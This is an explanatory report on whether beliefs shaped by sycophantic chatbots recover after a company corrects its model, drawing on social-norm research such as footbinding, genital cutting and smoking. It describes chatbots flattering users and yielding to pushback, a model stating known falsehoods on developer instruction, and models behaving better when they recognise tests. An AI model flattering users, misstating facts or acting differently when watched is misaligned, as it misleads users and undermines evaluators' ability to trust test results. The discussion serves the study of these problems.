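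How hard a convention is to overturn may also depend on its content. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a similar naming game among language models, in which it took a larger committed minority to overturn a name the models were already inclined to choose. One group running on a Llama model abandoned an unpopular name with no committed minority. People might likewise hold more firmly to a shared view that they found attractive before any chatbot praised it.

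The naming game differs from a social norm because participants had no attachment to the old name and no reason to disapprove of the new one. The minority also never gave in, whereas people who privately doubt a view may conform for as long as most others do.

### Experiments on norms that people no longer want

Andreoni and colleagues tested a situation closer to the open-plan office. They had 1,020 students play in 54 groups, usually of 20. In each round, every student was paired with a random partner and chose blue or green. Students who chose differently from their partner paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group chose the other colour. At first, everyone earned more from blue, and it became the norm. The researchers then changed the payments for one student at a time, in random order, until everyone would earn more from green.

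Six groups played each version of the game. The threshold in the table is the share of players who must switch before even those who don't expect to influence others have a reason to follow.

| Version | Threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Standard version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
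| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers if green won | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| A poll of the group's preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

Groups with a threshold below about 35% nearly always changed, because enough students were willing to go first. These students tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conforming. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. The open-plan office, with its threshold of one third, would probably have changed in an experiment like this one. An unwanted view is more likely to survive where dissenters have more to lose or fewer people are bold.

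Students who could set the penalty made matters worse by raising it over time, especially after losing money because their choice didn't match their partner's. Faster news didn't help much either, and in most groups it discouraged attempts to start a change. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that potential leaders learned too quickly that most others were still choosing blue.

Researchers disagree about why people keep up bad norms. One view is that people don't know what others want, and the other is that they may know but not want to move first. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2019), in *‘Everybody’s doing it’*, studied how information about other people's preferences affected a bad norm. They found clear support for the idea that pluralistic ignorance, or misjudging what others want, sustains it. They also found that the strength of social interactions mattered.

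In the standard version of Andreoni and colleagues' game, however, students knew how quickly preferences were changing. They could work out that most of the group would eventually prefer green, yet all six groups kept choosing blue. The two results are compatible if ignorance helps a bad norm survive but isn't necessary for it. The poll may have worked because it gave students a signal from their own group when all of them could act on it.

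Bicchieri similarly distinguishes between conventions and norms when people misjudge one another. Telling students that their peers drink less than they assume can reduce drinking if the students are only copying what they believe others do. Students who also fear disapproval need reason to believe that others will change too and won't punish them for drinking less.

### When could flattery create a norm?

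Nobody has tested these theories on people who use sycophantic AI, so applying them to flattery only gives predictions. The first is fairly hopeful. Most beliefs that flattery produces seem unlikely to become norms, because a chatbot flatters people privately and supports whichever view they bring to it. If it persuades someone that their sister owes them an apology, no wider group expects them to keep saying so, and the sister's own chatbot may have told her the opposite. The person might still hold the belief for their own reasons, but probably not out of fear of disapproval.

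This changes if people with similar beliefs find one another. Suppose 1,000 people belong to a forum for people who have cut off their relatives. After a company corrects its chatbot, 300 of them begin to doubt their decision. If speaking out is as risky as in the office, those 300 are too few to pass the threshold, and they keep their doubts to themselves. New members see only posts in favour of cutting relatives off, and may become convinced that it is right without ever having used the flattering version of the chatbot.

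Some of the doubters would leave, since leaving a forum is easier than leaving a job or a family. Leaving would free them from the pressure to conform but make the remaining members more united. A researcher who read only the forum's posts would find no recovery, while one who privately surveyed current and former members would find 300 people who had changed their minds. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes the general difficulty of telling whether a norm reflects what people now think or persists because of its history (hysteresis).

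A norm could also form around using the chatbot. In the office where staff attach its approval to their proposals, the practice might start as one manager's habit. Once most proposals include its approval, a proposal without it looks careless. Staff might then keep treating approval as proof of quality, even if they all privately know that the chatbot approves almost everything.

Correcting the chatbot might not end this practice, but would make it less harmful, because people could learn something about a proposal from the chatbot's approval. But the old version's approvals would still be on file, and questioning them could mean questioning a colleague's successful project. If staff chose their own chatbots, the first person to switch to a stricter one would also get worse assessments than everyone else, so each of them would have a reason to wait.

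More speculatively, people may come to expect their friends to agree with them as the chatbot does. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. If a group of friends began to think loyalty means always taking each other's side, anyone who said the sister had a point would risk seeming disloyal. The friends could keep enforcing that rule after the company had corrected the chatbot.

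Where a norm has formed, publicly announcing that the chatbot was sycophantic might work better than telling each user privately. A private message can change what an employee thinks of the chatbot's approval without changing what they expect their colleagues to say about it. After a public announcement, employees know that their colleagues have heard the news too, which Bicchieri gives as one reason the media can change behaviour. They may still hesitate to submit a proposal without the chatbot's approval. An anonymous poll could show them how many colleagues also want to stop seeking it, and if they all agreed to stop on the same day, no one would have to go first.

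## How were entrenched social norms abandoned in the past?

In the late nineteenth century, some Chinese parents promised one another not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Footbinding had lasted for centuries, but it ended quickly wherever it ended. Researchers still disagree about whether the promises contributed much to its decline.

In a survey of research on changing norms, Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) divides what people get from an action into its intrinsic value, its material payoff and its effect on their dealings with others. Most disputes about how a norm ended concern which of these changed.

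### The marriage pledge

Footbinding usually began when a girl was about six. Her mother bent the four smaller toes under the foot and kept it tightly wrapped day and night, to mould a foot about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died of the complications. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that even parents who opposed the practice bound their daughters' feet because they thought it necessary for a proper marriage. A family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter's marriage prospects without changing what anyone else did.

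| Year | Event | Share with bound feet in Tinghsien |
|---|---|---|
| 1665 | China's Manchu rulers try to abolish footbinding and fail | |
| 1847 | A second Manchu edict fails | |
| 1874 | Missionaries found the first society whose members make the pledge | |
| 1889 | | 99% |
| 1895 | Western women found the national Natural Foot Society | |
| 1897 | Chinese reformers found a society that eventually has 300,000 members | |
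| 1899 | | 94% |
| 1912 | The new Nationalist government bans footbinding | |
| 1919 | | 0% |

The sociologist Sidney Gamble collected the figures for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing. They presumably cover successive groups of girls. They can't cover all the women who lived there, because the most tightly bound feet never regained their shape. Parents in Tinghsien stopped binding their daughters' feet within about 20 years, but many older women must have had bound feet for the rest of their lives.

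Mackie thinks the pledge worked where the bans had failed because it guaranteed that some families' sons would marry women with natural feet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 families marry among themselves. If 25 make the pledge, their children have enough possible partners for all 25 to be better off than when everybody practised binding. But a family outside the group still does better to bind its daughters until 33 families have stopped. The 25 then campaign about the harm binding does. As other families come to value natural feet more, the number that must stop before an outsider will follow drops from 33 to 8. Since 25 have already stopped, the other 75 join them.

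In this account, a campaign can change many minds before it changes anyone's behaviour. Mackie therefore advises reformers to measure their progress by people's attitudes. He also thinks it helped that reformers told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet. Parents could hardly test whether a daughter with natural feet would find a good husband without risking her future. Someone who has cut off their sister on a chatbot's advice has a milder version of this problem, since they can only learn whether a reconciliation would go well by attempting one.

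### Factory cloth

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, the anthropologists Bossen and Gates looked for the cause of footbinding in girls' work. They interviewed elderly women in villages across China. One described how her mother had bound her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven, made her walk home and then sat her down to spin thread. Girls often learned to spin at about the age when binding began, and a girl who could barely walk was more likely to stay at her work. According to CNN's *Work, not sex?* (2017), they found that footbinding lasted longest where making cloth at home still paid, and declined when cheaper factory cloth arrived. Jiao, in a review of the book, notes that they reached the same conclusion even for Ding county, which is Gamble's Tinghsien.

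*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) tested this idea with two surveys covering about 7,500 women born before 1943. Women who had made goods for sale as girls had about 60% higher odds of having had their feet bound, although in one of the surveys this result did not hold under a stricter check. Whether a woman had heard of a ban on footbinding as a girl made no difference.

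This is weaker evidence against the bans than it seems, because the researchers asked what the girls knew, while their mothers usually decided whether to bind their feet. The surveys also covered mainly rural, inland areas, where the custom lasted longest. In the coastal cities, campaigns, bans and factories arrived within two decades of each other, and no survey from the time can separate their effects. In the survey that asked about mothers, the odds of having bound feet were about six times as high for women whose mothers had them as for women whose mothers did not. Custom may explain this, but so may skill, since some women said they had escaped binding because no one at home knew how to do it.

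Parents do seem to have been largely wrong about marriage. Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that 99% of the women interviewed had married, although only about a third still had bound feet at the time. Binding was associated with marrying into a better-off family in only 2 of 28 counties. Yet women still believed binding improved a girl's prospects even as the custom ended. This is the reverse of the open-plan office, where the praise could continue after people had stopped believing it. People could likewise stop acting on something a chatbot told them but still believe it, and a researcher who measured only behaviour would mistakenly report a recovery.

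None of this rules out the marriage explanation. Parents act on what they expect, even if they are wrong, and Jiao points out that Bossen and Gates did not measure marriage prospects, so they couldn't show that work mattered more. *Bound feet*, an encyclopedia article, also cites a 2018 study by Shepherd that found no link between handicrafts and binding in Hebei, the province that includes Ding county. Mackie argues that the two explanations are compatible, because families openly weighed a daughter's marriage against their need for her labour. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) supports at least the point about labour. Footbinding was less common in counties better suited to rice than to wheat, and rice needed more work from women in the fields.

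### Taiwan, where women unbound their feet

Taiwan provides better evidence because its census recorded which women had bound feet and which had unbound them. The Japanese colonial government, which ruled the island from 1895, disapproved of foot-binding but at first avoided a ban for fear of a backlash. Instead it placed articles in newspapers, sent doctors into schools and funded local natural-foot societies.

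After ten years, the campaign had probably persuaded many parents. In 1905, about 55% of girls aged 11 to 15 had bound feet, compared with 75–80% of women over 25. But only 0.7% of women whose feet were already bound had unbound them. Unbinding was painful and restored only part of a woman's strength and mobility, but by 1915, 63% had done it.

*Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) attributes much of the decline of foot-binding in Taiwan to sugarcane. The land planted with cane grew ninefold between 1903 and 1918, and a field of cane needed five times as much women's labour as a field of rice. Women unbound their feet more often in townships where cane spread further. Because those townships might have differed in other ways, the study uses the routes of railways that carried only cane to isolate the crop's effect. It estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of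 land under cane raised the proportion of women who unbound their feet by 19 percentage points. The government did not outlaw the binding of young girls' feet until 1915, when most of the unbinding had already happened. By 1920, 11% of women in the Hoklo majority still had bound feet, down from 68% in 1905.

Marriage affected foot-binding in Taiwan too. The Hakka minority did not bind feet, and Hakka men did not look for brides with bound feet. Hoklo women were less likely to have bound feet where more Hakka lived nearby, and the rate dropped sharply once the Hakka made up about 6% of a village or district. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that Hoklo women were simply copying their neighbours.

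Taiwan's case is the most relevant of these to reversal because it lets us compare preventing a harm with undoing one. The campaign protected many girls, but most women with bound feet did not unbind them until they had something to gain from it. Similarly, the person who cut off their sister might reconsider only when something makes the estrangement harder to live with, such as a parent's illness.

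### Public declarations in Senegal

Mackie wrote about footbinding because he hoped the pledge could help end female genital cutting, the removal or injury of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. He saw signs that marriage also sustained this practice. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60% of the women thought it should end, but 66% planned to have it done to their own daughters. One village in northern Sudan had switched to a milder form around 1969. A group of women there who had undergone the severe form were still unmarried, while their younger sisters and cousins had found husbands.

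Some villages in Senegal soon tried a pledge of their own, though the people behind it had never heard of Mackie's article. The villagers had been taking classes run by Tostan, a Senegalese organisation. The classes met three times a week for six months and covered health and human rights as well as cutting. In 1998 Mackie learned that the pledge had succeeded in the village of Malicounda and was spreading to others nearby. Ball summarises an evaluation in southern Senegal that compared participants with people in villages without the programme.

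| | Programme participants | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| Women who approved of cutting | 72% before, 16% after | 89% before, 60% after |
| Daughters aged 5–10 who had not undergone it | 21% before, 49% after | No change |

Approval also fell by 29 points in the comparison villages, so about half of the 56-point fall among participants might have happened anyway. Women who had spent six months in classes that criticised cutting also knew which answer the interviewers hoped to hear. The figures for daughters are more persuasive, though they too rely on what families reported. *The effectiveness of a community-based education program on abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting* also reports that even people in the programme's villages who had not attended the classes became more critical of cutting, which is consistent with participants influencing their neighbours.

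Declaring an end to female genital cutting did not fully end it. Diop, Moreau and Benga (2008), in *Evaluation of the long-term impact of the TOSTAN programme*, returned to villages that had joined the programme about ten years earlier. Many had stopped the practice after declaring they would, but a lack of follow-up and support was a serious obstacle. The researchers recommended continuing to help both the villages and the families that had given it up.

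### Neighbours who disagree

If families keep up female genital cutting because they need to match one another, it should be either very common or very rare in any given community. Communities ranked by their rate of cutting should therefore show a sudden jump from low to high. *Social tipping our way* (Efferson, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) revisits a 2015 study by Efferson, Vogt and others that looked for this jump in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Instead of relying on parents' reports, the researchers checked girls' feet for henna, which families traditionally apply when a girl is cut.

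They found that the rates rose gradually from one community to the next, with no jump, and that families who practised cutting lived beside families who didn't. Communities halfway through a change would also look mixed, but if such changes are fast, few should be halfway through at any one time. Efferson's account of the fieldwork mentions a study of 13 West African countries that reached similar conclusions. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* also reaches similar conclusions and says that public declarations have had mixed success.

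These findings are compatible with conformity, and Efferson and colleagues say that families do care about following local practice. But families also differ in how much they want to continue cutting, and marriage is only one of their reasons for it. *The role of older women in contesting norms associated with female genital mutilation/cutting* lists others, including ethnic identity, religion and ideas of modesty. Such differences between families can prevent a whole community from tipping even if every family in it is a conformist.

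### When a tipping strategy fails

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, work out when persuading some families will lead the rest to follow. If *q*ₜ is the share of families who have stopped at time *t*, and *F*(*q*) is the share who will stop once a share *q* has done so, then

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*q*ₜ).

Whether the change spreads depends on the shape of *F* and on which families a campaign persuades first. In a hypothetical village of 100 families, 30 are willing to stop once 20 have stopped, another 30 once 50 have, and the most resistant 40 once 65 have. A campaign can afford to persuade 30 families outright.

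| Families the campaign persuades | Stopped after the campaign | Stopped in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 most willing | 30 | 30 |
| 30 chosen at random | 30 | 100 |
| 30 of the most resistant | 30 | 100 |

If the campaign persuades the 30 willing families, no one is left who would have followed easily, and the next group won't stop until 50 families have. If it persuades 30 resistant families instead, the willing ones see them stop and join them. That makes 60, which is enough for the middle group to stop, and then the last ten families do too.

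Efferson, Ehret and colleagues ran an experiment with groups of 12 people who earned money for making the same choice as a partner. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers paid four members, a third of the group, to switch to the other. In Centola and colleagues' naming game, 25% had been enough to change the group's choice. When the researchers paid the four members most willing to switch, only about 26% of the unpaid members chose the new option in the final round, compared with about 80% when they paid the four most resistant.

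In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of female genital cutting were the least likely to respond to a campaign against it. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr therefore recommend trying to reach a random cross-section of a community, whereas many programmes have worked with people already open to change. In their simulations, random selection was also the most reliable choice when people mainly associated with others who shared their views.

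A notice about sycophancy would have the same weakness if reading it were optional. In the forum for people who have cut off their relatives, members who already had doubts would be the most likely to take the notice seriously.

A campaign can also make a norm stronger. In 1956, a council of local men in the Meru district of Kenya banned genital cutting. Many people saw the council as a tool of the colonial authorities, and thousands defied the ban over the next three years. Some girls cut one another with razor blades. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr explain that when a practice marks membership of a group, members may keep it because outsiders reject it. Correcting a chatbot is unlikely to provoke similar defiance, but if a government campaign told the forum's members that a chatbot had misled them, they might unite against the campaign.

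Partial success may make further change less likely. La Ferrara (2025) studied whether a milder form of female genital cutting in Somalia could be a step towards ending the practice. Families may find it easier to give up cutting in stages, but those who have adopted the milder form have less reason to go further. Similarly, the forum's members might agree that some people break off contact with relatives too quickly, then feel no need to reconsider anything else.

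### The slow decline of smoking

Smoking declined much more gradually than footbinding, and laws and prices caused much of the decline. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that cigarettes cause lung cancer. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The share was still about 37% ten years after the report and fell to about 12% only in the early 2020s.

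Over those decades, governments taxed cigarettes, took cigarette advertisements off television and banned smoking in offices and restaurants. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10% rise in tobacco prices reduces tobacco use by about 4% in rich countries. Smoke-free offices also made smoking at work less normal, and people no longer had to ask a colleague to put a cigarette out.

The gradual decline in smoking makes sense because smokers didn't need to wait for others to quit. Someone who quit alone got most of the health benefit straight away, whereas parents who stopped foot-binding alone feared their daughter would struggle to marry. Nicotine is also addictive, so many people who wanted to stop smoking could not. Most beliefs that come from flattery are probably closer to smoking in that people can give them up alone, since few are likely to become norms. If people do so at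 different times, the average belief would move back gradually, with no sudden drop to show that a correction was working.

### A restraint that disappeared quickly

A norm can also collapse when most people would rather keep it. Before the 2016 US presidential election, many Americans who disliked immigration were reluctant to let others know. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) measured this reluctance in *From Extreme to Mainstream* by offering people in strongly Republican states a small payment if they let the researchers donate to an anti-immigration organisation in their name. About half accepted when their choice was anonymous, but only about a third did when they thought someone might find out.

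Participants who were told that Donald Trump was certain to win their state were about as willing to accept publicly as privately. After Trump won, the gap between public and private acceptance disappeared among the other participants too. Private acceptance had not risen, so the election seems to have made people more willing to show their views without changing those views. A second experiment found that people judged someone less harshly for expressing a xenophobic view where that view was more popular.

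This took weeks rather than decades, perhaps because nobody had to organise it and everyone knew that the others had heard the result. A 2022 review, quoted in a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, likewise warns that norms "can unravel quickly following key political events".

The effects of a chatbot's flattery could surface in the same way. Suppose flattery has made many people surer of a hostile opinion they keep to themselves. Surveys of what people say openly might show no change for years, until an election or a celebrity's remark makes the opinion seem acceptable. If the company had corrected its chatbot in the meantime, the shift would appear to have begun after the flattery stopped.

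### Norms that did not end

Information alone rarely ended these practices. Influential Chinese writers condemned footbinding throughout the nineteenth century, with no apparent effect, and Taiwan's campaigners could not persuade women to unbind their feet. People changed when they could see others commit to stopping, as in Senegal, or when the practice began to cost them more, as in the cane fields. Change was often fast once it began, even after centuries of stability.

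However, people tend to write histories of norms that ended, and sudden endings attract more attention than slow ones. A historian of footbinding in 1850 would have found two failed bans and no sign that the custom was about to disappear. Female genital cutting is in a similar position in much of Sudan today. A Greek geographer described it on the Red Sea coast in the second century BC, and it has outlasted colonial bans. *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* reports that 87% of Sudanese women aged 15 to 49 have undergone it and that 52% of women think it should stop. The rate is falling only modestly among younger women. Mackie's theory predicts that a convention will end quickly if it ends at all, but it doesn't help estimate how many conventions will end.

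The practices in these histories also differ from anything a chatbot has produced so far. Most had lasted for generations, and parents passed them on to children who had no say. A belief that someone has held for two years, and discussed mainly with a chatbot, is much less entrenched and should usually be easier to give up. But reformers also have less to work with. A pledge succeeds because other people can see whether its members keep it, as Chinese parents could when a neighbour's daughter had natural feet. Nobody can see whether a neighbour has become less sure that their sister was to blame.

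## Would a corrected model be used, trusted and kept?

Someone who begins to doubt that their sister was to blame may well ask a chatbot about it again. If the company has corrected the chatbot, its answer could help them reconsider. But by then they may have switched to a chatbot that flatters them more, or the company may have brought the old model back because customers missed it. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for that reason in 2025.

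### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. For GPT-4o's users, this was in effect a partial correction, because GPT-5 flattered them less. Users protested, and within a week OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

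On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and it did so on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing the model on any given day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted to keep it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so even 0.1% could have been several hundred thousand people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, software developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products, so a determined user could look for another company's app that ran on it.

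The people who protested may have missed a familiar tone, or a tool they had learned to work with, so the protests don't prove that they wanted flattery. OpenAI responded by changing the personality of its newer models and letting users choose a friendly style or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. In principle, a chatbot can keep a warm tone and still disagree with users, for example by advising someone not to put their savings into a restaurant.

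### Would people stay with a model that flatters them less?

Experiments provide more direct evidence that people like agreement itself. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) points out that the same participants thought the flattering and critical chatbots about equally objective. If people can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them, they have little reason to look for one that doesn't.

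The preference for agreeable answers may be too weak to make many people switch products. In the rating datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the more agreeable one. But the few who do switch could be those most influenced by flattery. Suppose flattery has raised the confidence of 80 users by 5 points and that of another 20 by 30, an average of 10. The company corrects its chatbot, the 80 recover fully, and the 20 leave for a flattering rival. A survey of the remaining customers would show complete recovery, but average confidence across all 100 people would still be 6 points too high.

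A company might therefore do more good with a gentler correction. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, a user with no natural leaning recovers fully, but more slowly, if some of the chatbot's echo remains and the gain is below the threshold. If a strict chatbot drove away 30 users in 100 and a gentler one drove away only 5, 25 more users would eventually recover with the gentler one. If the gain stayed above the threshold, no user would recover fully, even if the chatbot kept them all.

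People can also stay with the same chatbot and tell it to take their side. Anthropic's tests count only "unprompted" praise, agreement and apology as sycophancy, so a model could do very well on them and still flatter anyone who asked. Developers who build products on a model can give it instructions too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow a developer's instruction to state something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A companion app could use this to have the model tell every user that their poems were brilliant.

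### What companies gain from flattery

A company that earns money from subscriptions or from the time people spend with its product has a reason to tolerate some sycophancy. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o shows how quickly customers can get a change reversed, whatever its benefits. OpenAI only had to respond to what its customers asked for, without intending to flatter anyone, much as it had responded to their thumbs-up clicks in its April update.

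Other pressures work against flattery. A business that pays for help with its software loses money if the chatbot approves faulty code, and the US Attorneys General have threatened AI companies with legal consequences. These pressures are probably weakest for private matters such as quarrels, where the flattering answer pleases the customer and the other person, who might object, isn't in the conversation.

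Removing flattery may also make a chatbot less pleasant in other ways. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more inclined to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Mythos 5.1 was also less sycophantic than its predecessors, but did worse than Mythos 5 on both warmth and wet-blanket replies. The reports don't show that one change caused the other. Still, OpenAI has promised to make ChatGPT less preachy and less overcautious because users complained. A company that did this carelessly could bring some of the flattery back.

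### How sycophantic are chatbots in late 2026?

Chatbots have become better at keeping to the facts when a user insists on something false. University of Arizona's *Study* (2026) describes tests of seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in long conversations that repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements, and all seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. In another study, reported by TWiT.tv, an AI played a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and more of the chatbots had given in by the later turns.

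The podcaster Mikah Sargent then tried the newer GPT-6. Sargent challenged it three times, with growing frustration, either saying that the capital of Australia was Sydney or telling it to check again, and did the same with the claim that 51 is prime. GPT-6 kept to the right answer every time.

GPT-6 was less firm about a personal conflict. Sargent invented a story in which Alex cancels on Jordan's birthday dinner an hour beforehand to finish some work, and told it once as Alex and once as Jordan. Both times, GPT-6 said Alex was more to blame. But when Sargent, as Alex, objected twice without adding any facts, GPT-6 softened its verdict until it called Alex "only slightly" more at fault. This was one story in a handful of chats, so it can't show how often GPT-6 gives way. If it is typical, the remaining sycophancy is mostly in judgments of people and plans, the beliefs that outside evidence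 is least likely to correct.

Anthropic's tests are much larger but don't separate the two kinds of sycophancy. For each model, an AI investigator ran about 4,100 sessions of simulated situations, and another AI scored the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so we can't use them to estimate what share of real conversations still contain flattery. The tests also include few very long conversations, the kind in which Allan Brooks's delusion developed over three weeks.

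A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of the internal activity of the newer Mythos 5.2. The analysis linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made in 43% of its test transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for another recent model, Opus 5. cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If models flatter less when they suspect a test, people encounter more sycophancy in everyday use than the scores suggest. The comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is more reliable, because the two recognised tests about equally often.

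Training a model not to flatter in one situation may have little effect in others. Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, reported that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company could therefore train its chatbot to criticise weak essays and find that it still sides with users in their quarrels.

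Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests could already measure. They name sycophancy as an example of such behaviour. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

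These results are compatible with Lindsey's, because a good test makes it much easier to tell whether a fix has worked. An automatic test can more easily check whether a model has abandoned the right answer about Australia's capital than whether Alex deserved more of the blame. A company that trains mainly on what it can score may therefore leave social flattery largely unchanged.

### Could a new model inherit old errors?

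A model that never flatters anyone still learns from people whom earlier models flattered. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 on public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models. The model's knowledge extends to June 2026, more than three years after chatbots came into wide use. Anthropic also pays people to compare answers and choose the better one. Old errors could reach a new model through people's writing or their ratings, and the ratings are probably more worrying.

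An error passed on through written text tends to become diluted. Suppose flattery has left the public 10 points too confident in a diet, and 30% of a new model's training text about the diet comes from people the flattery influenced. The model might then overstate the case by 3 points. If the public has otherwise recovered but moves halfway towards the model's view, it will be 1.5 points too confident when the next model is trained on its writing. After one more round, the error would be about 0.2 points. In this example, passing the error from model to model would slow the recovery but couldn't prevent it.

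Many of the errors caused by flattery would also cancel out. If two sisters quarrelled and each one's chatbot encouraged her to post online that she was blameless, a new model would be trained on both accounts. It would be more likely to inherit an error that most users shared, or the habit of sounding too sure.

Ratings are different because training can magnify them, as Shapira and colleagues showed. After a year of praise from a chatbot, a rater may find an ordinary answer cold and mark it down. If the next model then learned to flatter a little more, and its users came to expect still more flattery, the error would grow with each model. This is a guess that researchers haven't confirmed by observation. The nearest evidence is Qiu and colleagues' preliminary finding that the range of ideas in users' messages narrowed after some model updates, which may have nothing to do with flattery.

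New evidence limits both routes if it doesn't come from the people whose beliefs are in question. A clinical trial of the diet would measure patients' weight, which doesn't depend on how confident the public has become. In mathematics and programming, companies can reward a model for a proof or program that passes an automatic check, so the raters' taste matters less. They can also have a nutrition researcher rate the answers about diets, but this is only a partial protection, since experts use chatbots too and may enjoy agreement as much as anyone.

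All this helps least where people have written little and nobody can check the answer. The University of Arizona found that models were more easily misled on obscure topics, which suggests that a few mistaken accounts could have more influence there. A theory popular in one online forum may make up most of what a model reads about the subject. For questions such as how much a grown child owes their parents, a company can't buy verified data, and experts may disagree.

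### Would admitting the flattery damage trust?

If a company tells the public that its chatbot used to flatter them, people have a reason to doubt the new one. The amount of harm would depend on whether the new chatbot agrees or disagrees with them.

Suppose a corrected chatbot praises 80% of good business plans and 20% of bad ones. A user who trusts it, and who initially thinks their plan has a 50% chance of being good, should raise that to 80% if the chatbot praises the plan and lower it to 20% if it criticises it. Now suppose the company's admission leaves the user thinking there is a 50% chance that the chatbot still praises everything.

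| The chatbot's reply | Confidence of a user who trusts it | Confidence of a user who suspects flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 80% | 60% |
| Criticises the plan | 20% | 20% |

The admission gives users a reason to discount the chatbot's praise, which a flatterer would have given anyway, but not its criticism, which a flatterer would never have given. So for users who reason this way, the admission wouldn't weaken criticism, which matters most for undoing flattery. It would do some harm to people whose plans are good, because they could no longer get much reassurance from the chatbot.

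Real users may not reason this way. Some might conclude that the company can't build a reliable chatbot and ignore the chatbot's criticism too, especially since people tend to see a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased. Others might trust the chatbot less but still be influenced just as much by its praise, as happened with the warning labels.

The number of people using ChatGPT each week nearly doubled in the year after OpenAI apologised for the April 2025 update, which suggests that a company can admit this kind of mistake without losing its customers. However, user numbers don't measure how much people believed of what they read, and many of these users were new and may never have heard of the apology.

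### What could a company add to the fix?

Several measures could change beliefs that a better model would not. Researchers have tested a version of each, but mostly on other kinds of belief.

| Measure | What researchers have tested | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notices to affected users | Warning labels, and explanations after an experiment | A company's notice to past users about what its chatbot endorsed |
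| Conversations about a person's own reasons | AI conversations about conspiracy theories and election fraud | The same for quarrels, plans and people's views of themselves |
| Prompts that invite outside views | Asking people to consider the opposite of their conclusion | A chatbot that does this whenever a user seeks approval |
| Monitoring belief diversity | A measure of the range of ideas in old chat records | Continuous monitoring that leads a company to act |

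Since general warnings have mostly failed, a company could have the corrected model search users' stored conversations for times when the old model endorsed a risky decision. The investor would then receive a message about the restaurant rather than about chatbots in general. The message could list questions the old model had failed to ask, such as how much rent the friend will pay. Many users would dislike learning that the company had gone back through their private conversations, and the new model would sometimes flag good advice. Some users probably wouldn't read the message, and those who gave up the product long ago might have changed their email address.

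Conversations about a person's own reasons have the best evidence, since they lowered belief even among people with strong convictions. But the participants in those experiments had agreed to take part, and the AI had facts to offer them. A past user of a flattering chatbot would have to raise the subject again. The company would also need to start a fresh conversation, because corrected models often continue in the direction an older model took. Researchers could next try the method on personal plans, where at least some of the reasons can be checked, such as the friend's rent, even if nobody yet knows whether the restaurant will succeed.

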